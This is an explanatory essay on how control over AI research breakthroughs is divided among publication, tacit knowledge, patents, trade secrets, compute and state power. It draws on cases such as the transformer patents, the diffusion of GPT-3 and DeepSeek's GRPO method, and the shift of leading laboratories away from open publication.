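# Control over powerful AI research: publication, employment, sale and state secrecy

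## What exactly can be controlled in an AI breakthrough?

A breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) research is a discovery that lets people build more capable systems, or equally capable ones at much lower cost. Most of today's leading systems are large neural networks, which are programs containing billions of adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers as it processes enormous collections of text, images or other examples. Researchers call the tuning "training" and the finished program a "model". Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the few organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability. Control over a breakthrough helps determine which companies and states can build the strongest systems, and on what terms everyone else may use them.

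A breakthrough has several parts, and someone may have one without the others. A student who reads about a new training method may have no computers to try it on. A thief who copies a company's model can run it without knowing how the company made it.

### The parts of a breakthrough

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, distinguishes between the paper that describes an experiment, the code that ran it and the trained model it produced. A fuller list would also include people's know-how, the data and the computers.

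The paper contains the *algorithmic insight*, an idea about how to build or train a model that yields more capability from the same resources. Such an idea may fit on a page, and people can pass it on in conversation. The inventor can keep it secret, but once others know it, the inventor needs a legal right to stop them from using it.

*Tacit knowledge* is the know-how that people acquire by doing the work and papers do not convey, such as which of twenty plausible ideas deserves an expensive experiment, or what a training run looks like shortly before it fails. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), a report on a week of departures from the big laboratories, lists what the most sought-after researchers bring beyond papers and code: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. This knowledge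 spreads slowly, mostly between people who work side by side, and an employer can keep it only by retaining the people who have it.

Anyone with access to *code* can copy it in seconds, and a competent rival without access can often write an equivalent from a good description, given some engineering time. Companies protect code with passwords and contracts. The same is mostly true of *data*, except that much of the raw material is web text that every laboratory can collect, while customer records and answers from paid experts are kept private by their owners.

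*Model weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without needing the insight or data behind it. Weights are very expensive to produce but cheap to copy, so laboratories that want to keep them private store them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Some developers instead release open weights, with or without disclosing the training method and data. Anyone may download these weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

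The last part is *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. Nobody can copy a chip by downloading it, and two users cannot both use its full capacity at once. An owner can keep others from using a chip by locking it up, and a government can do so by blocking its shipment.

### Why ideas are hard to own

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. An algorithmic insight is non-rival, unlike a chip. If a second laboratory adopts a training method, the first can still use it as before, and may never learn that the second has it. The first laboratory does lose its lead, which may be worth a lot of money.

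Ideas are also hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962): a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he no longer needs to pay. Suppose a researcher tells a laboratory that she knows a trick that halves the cost of training, and the laboratory asks for proof. If she shows only her test results, its engineers cannot judge whether the trick would work on their own models, but if she explains it, they can start implementing it the same afternoon.

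Sellers can get around Arrow's problem in several ways. They can patent the idea before they discuss it, ask the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement, or sell something easier to protect than the idea, such as their own labour or their whole company. The problem is especially easy to avoid with a finished model, because a customer can test it thoroughly through paid access without seeing the weights or the method. It is therefore more serious for sellers of an insight than for sellers of a product built with it.

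Arrow also saw a conflict that sellers have no way to remove. Once knowledge exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of passing it on, but at that price the inventor earns nothing for producing it. People who argue for opening AI research rely on the gain to society, while those who argue for protecting it rely on the inventor's need for a return.

The economist David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets rather than to the inventor. These assets are the other things a firm needs to turn an invention into a product people buy. One of his cases is EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner and then lost the business to rivals with stronger sales and service organisations. A complementary asset has to be scarce for its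 owner to profit in this way, because the owner has no leverage over an inventor who can get it from many other suppliers.

In AI the scarce complements are chiefly compute, data and distribution (an established way to reach users, such as a search engine or an office program they already use). *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) describes how companies with large cloud businesses gave away machine-learning tools in the hope that customers would rent the computers to run them. Such companies can share ideas freely and still make money from the computing. In 2018 Amazon earned $25 billion from its cloud business, Microsoft $23 billion and Google $4 billion.

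### What the law protects

A *patent* gives an inventor the right, usually for twenty years from the application, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the country that granted the patent. In return, the inventor must describe the invention publicly. Patents can cover even very common AI methods. Techdirt's *Stupid Patent Of The Month* (2017) points to Google's patent on dropout, a routine technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and says the patent expires in 2032. Such patents are hard to enforce because the owner can rarely see what happens inside a rival's data centre.

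A *trade secret* is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue a person who steals it or breaks a promise of confidence, but has no claim against a rival who works it out independently. Training recipes, private data and unreleased weights all qualify. Teece noted that secrecy is a workable substitute for patents when a product does not reveal its underlying technology, which is largely the case for a model behind an internet service.

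*Copyright* protects the expression in a work, including a program's source code, against copying, but not the ideas or methods expressed. It can stop a rival from copying a laboratory's training code, but not from reading the paper and writing new code. It is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, which are calculated by a machine and not written by a person. So far, copyright has affected AI companies more as users of other people's work than as owners of their own. In July 2026, a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose writing it had used in training, as Brittain reported in *Anthropic sued for infringing neural network technology patents*.

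The *public domain* is the legal condition of knowledge or works that nobody owns and everybody may use. Things enter it when their protection runs out, when the law never protected them, or when an owner gives up the rights. Most of the mathematics in AI papers is in the public domain. Shevlane observes that nobody owns the knowledge in a conference paper, and that its authors can demand only a citation. He adds that they may still patent the technique, so a published method may not be free to use.

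Companies choose among these protections according to what outsiders can see. PatentVest, a patent consultancy, reviewed OpenAI's patents and found some on visible product features, such as the way ChatGPT edits a document, but none on how the company builds or trains its models. This is one consultancy's reading, but it makes sense because a patent on a hidden training method would publish the method and be hard to enforce.

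### The transformer

The transformer is the neural-network design behind almost all current language models, and the "T" in ChatGPT. Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, presented it in 2017. Earlier translation networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, and because each step had to wait for the one before, engineers could not spread the work over many processors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the waiting. Their network compares every word with every other word at once, through an operation that takes one line:

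Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query with the keys of all the words to get a score for each pair, then divides the scores by the square root of dₖ, the length of the lists, to keep them in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The network then adds up the values using these weights, so that each word takes in the most information from the words most relevant to it.

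Vaswani and colleagues write that this formula matches an existing form of attention except for the scaling factor. Their new step was to build a whole translation system on attention and drop the machinery that processed text word by word. On a standard English-to-German test, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 26.4 for the best earlier system. It also used less than a third of that system's training compute, the amount of calculation needed to train a model.

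*Attention Is All You Need* disclosed nearly everything a competitor needed, including the number of layers, the width of each layer and the learning rate schedule. The training data was a public set of 4.5 million sentence pairs. The larger model took three and a half days to train on a single machine with eight graphics processors, so a university department had enough computing power to repeat the experiment. Google also promoted the work in a blog post, *Transformer*, by co-author Uszkoreit (2017).

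OpenAI released its first transformer language model in 2018 and ChatGPT in 2022. Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* describes the alarm at Google, which had invented the transformer and had its own search engine, when a competitor reached the public first. By 2024, according to the AI chipmaker NVIDIA, other works had cited Google's transformer paper more than 100,000 times.

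The researchers took their tacit knowledge with them when they left. A footnote in the paper records who did what, and Neuron Makers' *The eight who scattered*, an anonymous web history, traces where several of them went. Seven of the eight founded or co-founded companies.

| Author | Part in the work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ashish Vaswani | Built the first transformer models, with Polosukhin | Adept, then Essential AI; Nvidia hired the Essential AI team in 2026 |
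| Noam Shazeer | Proposed the scaled attention formula and running several copies of it in parallel | Character.AI, back to Google, then OpenAI in 2026 |
| Niki Parmar | Tuned and tested model variants | Adept, then Essential AI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing the word-by-word networks with attention | Inceptive |
| Llion Jones | Wrote the initial code | Sakana AI |
| Aidan Gomez | Rebuilt the code, with Kaiser | Cohere |
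| Łukasz Kaiser | Rebuilt the code, with Gomez | OpenAI |
| Illia Polosukhin | Built the first transformer models, with Vaswani | NEAR Protocol |

Google paid more than $2 billion to get Shazeer and part of his Character.AI team back, Axios reports, and he left again in June 2026. The deal also included a licence to Character.AI's technology, so the price doesn't show exactly how much one person's knowledge was worth. But Google paid it years after the paper had become free for anyone to read.

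Google did own a patent. It filed the first application on 23 May 2017, twenty days before the paper appeared online, and the US patent office granted the version in Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020), *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks*. A popular explanation for why the patent has been harmless, given by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, is that it covers only models with both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. OpenAI's GPT models have only a decoder, so according to this explanation the patent doesn't cover them.

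The documents do not support this. The first claim of the 2020 patent describes a decoder with self-attention and names no encoder. Google also filed a separate application for the GPT type of design in October 2017 (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020, *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks*). Trea's *Ryan Sepassi*, a database page for one of the inventors, lists two resulting patents, dated January 2023 and January 2024. Google does not seem to have given up the rights, since the Canadian record, Google (2023), shows a patent issued in October 2023 and no dedication to the public.

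A likelier reason is that Google chose not to sue. A patent owner has to go to court to stop others from using an invention, and there is no public sign that Google has done so over the transformer. Google and DeepMind told a reporter, in a statement that Calvin and Leung quote, that they hold patents "defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others". A large company that sues a large rival can expect a countersuit over the rival's own patents, a standoff that a Google patent lawyer called "mutually assured destruction". Google might also have lost. The Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* made broad software patents harder to enforce, and a defendant could have pointed to the earlier work on attention that the patent itself cites. The patents also came late, with the first decoder-only patent issued seven weeks after ChatGPT launched.

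The standoff restrains only companies that sell their own AI products. OpenAI pledged in October 2024 to use its patents only defensively, and Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024) reports that observers took this as preparation for lawsuits, including suits from firms whose business is asserting patents. Patent owners with little to fear from a countersuit have since gone to court. In July 2026 a foundation that licenses the University of Tennessee's inventions sued Anthropic over two neural-network patents. Brittain describes the suit as probably the first patent case against the company. On 12 November 2026 a firm that holds the patents of two computer scientists sued Anthropic and OpenAI over five more, according to Reuters' *Anthropic et OpenAI poursuivis en justice pour violation présumée des brevets d'inventeurs*. The inventors had applied in 2015 and 2016, before the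 transformer existed, but Weld (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Attention Patent Infringement Claims*, describes the patents as covering attention. If such a plaintiff wins, users of the transformer could still have to pay for it, though to someone other than Google.

### Five routes to control

Control over an AI breakthrough depends partly on whether the discovery is published, kept secret or taken to a new employer. Publication gives every reader the insight, but it includes code, data or weights only if the publisher adds them. Leading laboratories now often keep discoveries secret, which preserves their lead until someone leaks the idea or finds it independently. Researchers who change employers take their tacit knowledge and any unpublished ideas they remember, while the files and machines stay with the old employer.

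The *sale* of a company transfers what it owns, including weights, patents and data centres, but its staff may resign. Some buyers therefore prefer a deal like Google's with Character.AI, in which they license the technology and hire the key people while the company continues to operate. *State power* transfers the right to decide to officials, who can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, block an export of chips or take command of a company. A government that seized a company would quickly get its weights and machines, but it would get the researchers' tacit knowledge only if they agreed to keep working.

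## Who gains when an AI breakthrough is published?

Anyone can read a published insight, but a frontier laboratory can test it on thousands of chips while a graduate student waits for a turn on eight. The effect of publication on the balance of power depends on how much the idea helps those with a lot of computing power compared with those who have little.

### More access and a higher frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as a conversion in two steps. A developer spends money on hardware and gets a number of calculations, and the training algorithm then turns those calculations into performance:

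performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Cheaper hardware improves fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ, so the same money buys more each year. A published insight improves fₐ for every reader who can use it.

As a result, the cost of a given level of performance falls and more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues also describe a *performance effect*, in which the same improvement lets each developer get more performance from an unchanged budget. The developer with the biggest budget therefore reaches new capabilities first. A mid-sized company reaches them some years later and a hobbyist later still, by which time the biggest spender has moved on to newer ones.

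An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. They multiply it by the efficiency gained from better algorithms to get *effective compute*. Suppose a leading laboratory can train with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 5 × 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. A certain capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, so the leader has it and the follower falls short by a factor of 20. One of them then discovers a method that makes training four times as efficient.

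| Illustrative case | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 100 |
| Leader discovers it and keeps it secret | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
| Follower discovers it and keeps it secret | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
| Either one publishes it | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 |

A leader that makes the discovery reaches 2 × 10²⁷ whether it publishes or not. By publishing, it gives up only the chance to raise the ratio to 400. A follower that makes the discovery gives up more by publishing, because the leader then gets a fourfold gain too, which reopens the gap the follower had narrowed.

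The follower may care less about the ratio than about getting the capability at all. If other published work makes training three times as efficient every year, and the follower never buys more hardware, its waiting time t satisfies 3ᵗ = 20, so t = ln 20 / ln 3, or about 2.7 years. Publishing the fourfold gain would cut the follower's wait by ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.3 years. The discovery also lets the leader train a capability that was previously out of its reach because it needed 10²⁷ FLOP. Even with the published method, the follower is still about 3.6 years away from that capability.

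Pilz and colleagues also consider cases where the assumptions behind such an example fail. Budgets grow over time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. A leader that raises its budget faster than everyone else pulls further ahead even if it publishes every idea. Leaders also keep some ideas secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, so a follower that depends on public progress may improve more slowly than the leader. Open weights, such as those of Meta's Llama 2, help followers much more directly, because followers can use the model without training it themselves.

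### Do small laboratories get the same gain?

The table multiplies both the leader's and the follower's compute by four. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether real improvements give everyone the same multiplier. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions behind that gain.

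Gundlach and colleagues first used ablation, replacing parts of a small transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. The parts included the way it encodes word order and the rule that adjusts its numbers during training. Most of the newer parts cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, these parts made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the word-by-word type of network that the transformer displaced. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

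They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, the refinements engineers have made to the transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

Extending these curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more text, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of the total. Both give larger gains to developers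 with more compute. For someone training at only 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved just twentyfold over the period, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law (the doubling of chip performance every two years) would give in a decade. Small developers may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from published ideas.

Suppose the new method in the invented example is worth a factor of four to the leader but only two to the follower. Publishing it raises the ratio from 100 to 200, whereas keeping it secret would raise the ratio to 400. Publication also gives the follower the capability more than seven months sooner than it would have had it without the paper. The gap is therefore wider than if nobody had found the method, but narrower than if the leader had kept it secret. People who argue about openness often make different comparisons. For a leader deciding whether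 to publish what it already knows, the relevant comparison is with secrecy.

These estimates are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), against 175 billion in GPT-3, and a small error in the slope of a curve produces a large error when the curve is extended that far. Gundlach and colleagues say that the multipliers are sensitive to how the LSTM scales, and that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's results. They also did no experiments on data and covered methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

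*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias toward large scale as conclusively shown, and describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until its owner has enough compute to exploit it. "Conclusively" is too strong, because the result rests mostly on one change of architecture, measured in tiny models. The direction of the effect seems right for the transformer, but nobody has shown that a typical new idea is worth less to a company with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP than to one with 5 × 10²⁶, both of which are far beyond the scale of these experiments.

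If some breakthroughs do help mainly those with large amounts of computing power, that affects who can discover them as well as who can use them. An idea that helps only in large training runs looks unremarkable in small ones, so a team with few chips may drop it before learning its value. The transformer did not have this problem because it outperformed its rivals even on a single machine.

### How GPT-3 spread

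OpenAI, a leading AI developer, published the architecture and training settings of its 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 in May 2020, but it kept the weights and let outsiders use the model only through a paid service. Ben Cottier traced what followed in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 report for Rethink Priorities. He studied nine models, using public documents and exchanges with about 30 experts.

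DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. It already had the chips, engineers and data, as did its sister laboratories at Google. Cottier thinks they had not been convinced that simply making a language model bigger would work so well. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of his study, estimates that GPT-3's example sped up both DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that work on larger models was already under way and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". The best-equipped rivals therefore benefited from learning that a much bigger model would work, and OpenAI could hardly have sold access to GPT-3 without revealing that.

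Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3. It scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. The obstacles were compute and experienced staff. Cottier estimates that computing for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and that computing for OPT-175B cost $6 million. Newer chips explain much of the difference. Meta managed with a core team of 11 people where OpenAI had 25, partly because it used Megatron-LM, free software from NVIDIA for training very large models. Cottier calls this process a *diffusion cascade*, in which other developers publish tools, data and smaller models, and each release fills in some of what the leader withheld.

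EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion parameters. Even that model depended on free chips from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted someone to test them. The collective copied many of its training settings from OpenAI's paper, which saved it about a month by Cottier's estimate. It lost about two months because it lacked open training code, and another four weeks assembling data.

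Cottier estimates that disclosing all of a model's training settings saves an imitator about 8% of the compute. This helps, but the imitator must still pay for the rest, and compute typically cost 16 times as much as salaries in these projects. He was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 appeared, the only known builders of comparable models were AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with universities or states.

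More people gained access when developers released model weights. Meta let approved researchers download OPT-175B in May 2022, and BigScience, a research collaboration that received €3 million of computing from French public agencies, soon released BLOOM to everyone. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could now run a model of this kind on their own, and that running BLOOM for a day, enough to produce 150 million words, cost $240 in computing.

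He acknowledges that many of his figures could be off by a factor of ten. All nine cases also come from a short period when leading laboratories still described their methods in detail. His ranking of the obstacles is more reliable than the individual numbers because it matches the order in which the followers caught up. The laboratories with the most compute caught up first, and the volunteers never quite did.

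### How DeepSeek's training method spread

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a reinforcement learning method and released the resulting models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is then adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Doing this well requires an estimate of the expected score, since a model learns little from a right answer to an easy question. The usual technique, PPO, trains a second large network just to predict that score.

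*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expected score. Each answer i then gets an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (scoreᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model tries a problem eight times and gets two answers right (score 1) and six wrong (score 0), the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, without needing the second network.

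A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the company applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3, its existing large general model. In the first experiment, it rewarded the model only for using the right format and for giving correct answers that a program could check, for example by running the code. The model learned to reason at length, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the longer process that fixed this. DeepSeek first trained the model on some examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, then trained it on about 800,000 examples that included the best of its own answers, and finally applied reinforcement learning again on a wider range of tasks.

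DeepSeek kept its training data and many of its settings private, so others had to work those out, which they did quickly. By May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) could compare fifteen reinforcement-learning projects that had followed R1. The phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company Skywork used GRPO. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, modified it and published the result as DAPO. The start-up StepFun kept the older algorithm PPO, as did TinyZero, which *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes as a low-cost replication from the University of California, Berkeley. The general recipe of rewarding a good base model for answers that a program can check therefore spread most widely, and the specific algorithm mattered less.

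Nearly all fifteen projects started from weights released by DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Xiaomi, an exception, trained its own base model. TinyZero used a Qwen model with three billion parameters, small enough for a university. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on 512 Nvidia chips. Many research groups could afford that, but only if someone else had already paid for the base model.

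Some teams skipped reinforcement learning and used *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The Light-R1 project trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on tens of thousands of R1's solutions to mathematics problems. The resulting model solved 73.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. Zhang and colleagues point out that Light-R1 started from a stronger version of Qwen than DeepSeek's model did. Another project reached 56.7% with just 1,000 worked examples from R1.

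The method also spread beyond mathematics. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that SWE-RL, a system trained with GRPO to repair software, solved 41.0% of the tasks in a human-checked test, the best result at the time for a medium-sized model. Later systems combined improvements from several sources. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, uses GRPO with two of ByteDance's changes. Theorists were still analysing the variants in July 2026 (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all reinforcement-learning work on language models in 2025 (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025).

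DeepSeek also gained, since it can use ByteDance's improvements as freely as ByteDance used GRPO. The benefit to the leading American laboratories is less clear. OpenAI had less to learn because it had released its own reasoning model, o1, before R1 appeared, and outsiders can't see which published techniques a secretive laboratory has adopted. The visible beneficiaries were Chinese competitors and researchers with modest budgets.

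### The gap between universities and companies

Universities once built many of the most compute-intensive AI models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for compute when they were released. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while industry-only teams made about 81% in 2022. Academic institutions working alone produced one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared that year.

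The gap has since widened. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies made nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks them, found none from academia. The compute used to train such models has been doubling about every five months, far faster than university budgets can grow.

The gap is milder in everyday research. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the hardware behind 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. Teams with industry members reported equipment five times as powerful as that of other teams, and about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 57.4% of the language-technology researchers surveyed said a lack of compute had stopped them from running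 experiments. Researchers at small companies reported some of the fewest chips but the least trouble running experiments, so the shortage depends partly on what people are trying to do. Many academics also study questions that don't need much compute, and their falling share of the largest models doesn't mean they have stopped making discoveries.

Academics increasingly work on models that companies have made. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model with open weights, and by 2021 about 3% of NeurIPS papers studied it or ran experiments on it. Academics could use a large, tested model for free, and Google received 65 papers' worth of outside research on its own model in a single year.

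### When publication spreads power and when it concentrates it

GPT-3 and R1 differed mostly in what readers needed in order to use the published method. GPT-3's method was public for two years before anyone outside a small group of well-funded organisations could use it, because using it meant paying for the whole training run. R1's method reached universities within months because they could download a base model and needed only a modest amount of further training. Publishing a method therefore spreads power to other rich companies, and releasing the weights spreads it further. People who download a model still depend on its developer for the next one, because they couldn't train it themselves.

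Who gains also depends on how the capability is used. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a leader gains almost nothing from doing it slightly better, so each published improvement lets others catch up. In financial trading or a lawsuit, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a small advantage can win most of the reward, so a follower may keep losing even with access to every published idea.

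Among companies with similar budgets, publication mainly shrinks the leader's head start. That spreads power within a small group and makes the race closer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a closer race leaves the companies less time for caution.

Publication concentrates power most when the people who have the idea lack the compute to use it fully. If a university team publishes a method that yields a twofold gain on its own machines and a tenfold gain in a large data centre, companies with such data centres benefit more than the team does. The team would not do much better by staying silent, since it would have no paper and still be unable to use the idea fully.

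Governments can change this by paying for computing, as France did for BLOOM. China has gone further. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations made a notable share of the large models from outside industry, with state laboratories providing money and machines. The United States also runs shared national computers for researchers, but its most research-intensive universities, classed as R1, accounted for about 71% of the users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*.

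## Why was AI research open, and why did leading laboratories stop publishing?

When Google published the transformer in 2017, it followed the custom of the field. Neural-network research had developed for decades in universities, where people publish what they find, and the companies that hired those researchers mostly let them keep publishing. From 2019 the leading laboratories began to withhold trained models, then the details of how they had built them, and eventually some of the ideas.

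### How open science rewards people for sharing

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that scientists treat discoveries as common property. A physicist may have a law named after her, but she cannot charge for it or forbid others to use it, and her colleagues disapprove of secrecy. Her reward is recognition for finding it first.

Scientists credit whoever announces a discovery first, so a researcher who keeps a result to herself may lose all the credit to a rival. A researcher who publishes also gains reputation as others build on her result, which gives her a reason to explain it well. Universities and funding agencies reward reputation with jobs and grants. This partly resolves Arrow's conflict between wide use of an idea and a return for its inventor, because the inventor earns her return by publishing the idea for anyone to use.

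The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David analysed this system of rewards in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994) and contrasted it with proprietary research, in which firms seek profit from discoveries and so have reason to hide or patent them. A chemist could run the same experiment in either setting, but the settings differ in what her employer wants from the result and whether she may talk about it. In a forerunner of that article, *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), they concluded that the two sets of goals conflict, and that open science, which gives its results away, will keep needing public subsidy.

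Open science gives society faster and more reliable progress for its money. As David (2003) explains in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, wide disclosure lets other researchers quickly discard findings that don't hold up and combine the ones that do. But because only the first to announce a finding gets the credit, scientists often hide unfinished work from competitors until they are ready to publish.

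### What scientists give up for permission to publish

If scientists value publishing, a company that allows it should be able to pay them less. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He collected the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received before they accepted a post. Many had several offers, so he could compare what different employers would pay the same person. Comparing salaries at open and secretive firms could have misled him, because the best scientists may get both more money and more freedom.

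In the 1999 working paper, Stern estimated that firms that let their scientists publish paid 25% less on average. The pattern held when he left out university jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

Stern's result also counts against the theory that publishing raises scientists' salaries by making them more productive. Scientists who take part in open science hear about academic discoveries sooner, which could increase their productivity. If this effect had dominated, the open firms would have offered higher salaries.

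The 25% discount may partly reflect other attractions, since a firm that allows publication may also give its scientists more freedom to choose their projects. The figure also comes from biologists in the 1990s, so it is a poor guide to the discount in AI. It does suggest that a laboratory that forbids publication will have to offer its researchers something else.

### Why companies published in the 2010s

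In the 2010s, technology companies needed people who mostly worked in universities. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, describes how they lured academics with bigger salaries and a promise that they could continue to publish. The bigger salaries fit Stern's finding because he compared companies with one another, not with universities. A professor who joined Google could get a large rise and still earn less than a secretive employer would have had to pay.

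Publishing also built a company's scientific reputation, which helped it recruit more researchers. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Google Research had released several hundred AI studies since 2019, and OpenAI's website listed 161 papers going back to 2016.

The companies got free research in return, as Google did when academics studied BERT. Outsiders may also see a use for something its inventor has set aside. Albergotti gives the example of the RISC processor, a simplified chip design that IBM conceived in 1975 and shelved because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley learned of it five years later and developed it with government money, and nearly every smartphone now has a processor of this kind.

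Laboratories could gain these benefits with little commercial risk while AI papers rarely led directly to a product that a competitor could sell. That changed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had built on the transformer, a design published by Google.

### From GPT-2 to the DeepMind embargo

The first well-known retreat from openness came before ChatGPT, and OpenAI justified it on safety grounds. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and warned that people could use it for "malicious purposes". It published the paper with only a smaller version of the model. When it released the full version eight months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

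While OpenAI was still holding back the full model, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers with papers accepted at two leading conferences about sharing their research. Of these, 84% said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same about the trained model. Most thought authors should be encouraged, but not required, to share code and training data. Fifty-nine percent also agreed that institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it.

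These figures suggest that many of OpenAI's peers would have accepted its decision to withhold GPT-2's weights for a time. Withholding its methods, however, would have broken a rule that nearly all of them supported. The survey took place in September and October 2019, well before ChatGPT, and only 17% of the 3,030 researchers contacted took part. Academics were more likely to respond than people in companies, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' views on what to share.

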